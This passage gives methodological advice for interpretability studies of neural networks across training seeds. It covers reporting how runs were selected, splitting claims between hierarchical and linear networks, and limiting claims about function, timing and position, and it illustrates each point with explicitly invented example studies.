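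If researchers analyze only some runs in detail, readers need to know how those runs were chosen and where they fall in the distribution. "We analyzed seed 7" is much less informative than "we analyzed seed 7, which scored 98% on the unfamiliar sentences, as did 28 of our 40 runs, while the other 12 scored below 5%". Researchers should also report any runs they set aside because the internal structure was hard to interpret.

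Researchers should then make separate claims for each group. In the same invented study, the head might occur in 25 of the 28 hierarchical networks and 4 of the 12 linear ones. Reporting only that 29 of 40 networks have it would hide this difference, which is the most useful part of the result. If the researchers ablated the head only in hierarchical networks, they should limit the causal claim to those.

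Claims about function, timing and position may need different limits, and Trott proposes wording them separately. For the study of ambiguous words, the timing claim would be that attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all nine additional runs. The position claim would be that the head with the most such attention was in layer 3 in about half of those runs and in layer 4 in the others. The function claim would be that disabling the layer-3 heads impaired performance in the one 14-million-parameter network where Rivière and Trott tried it.
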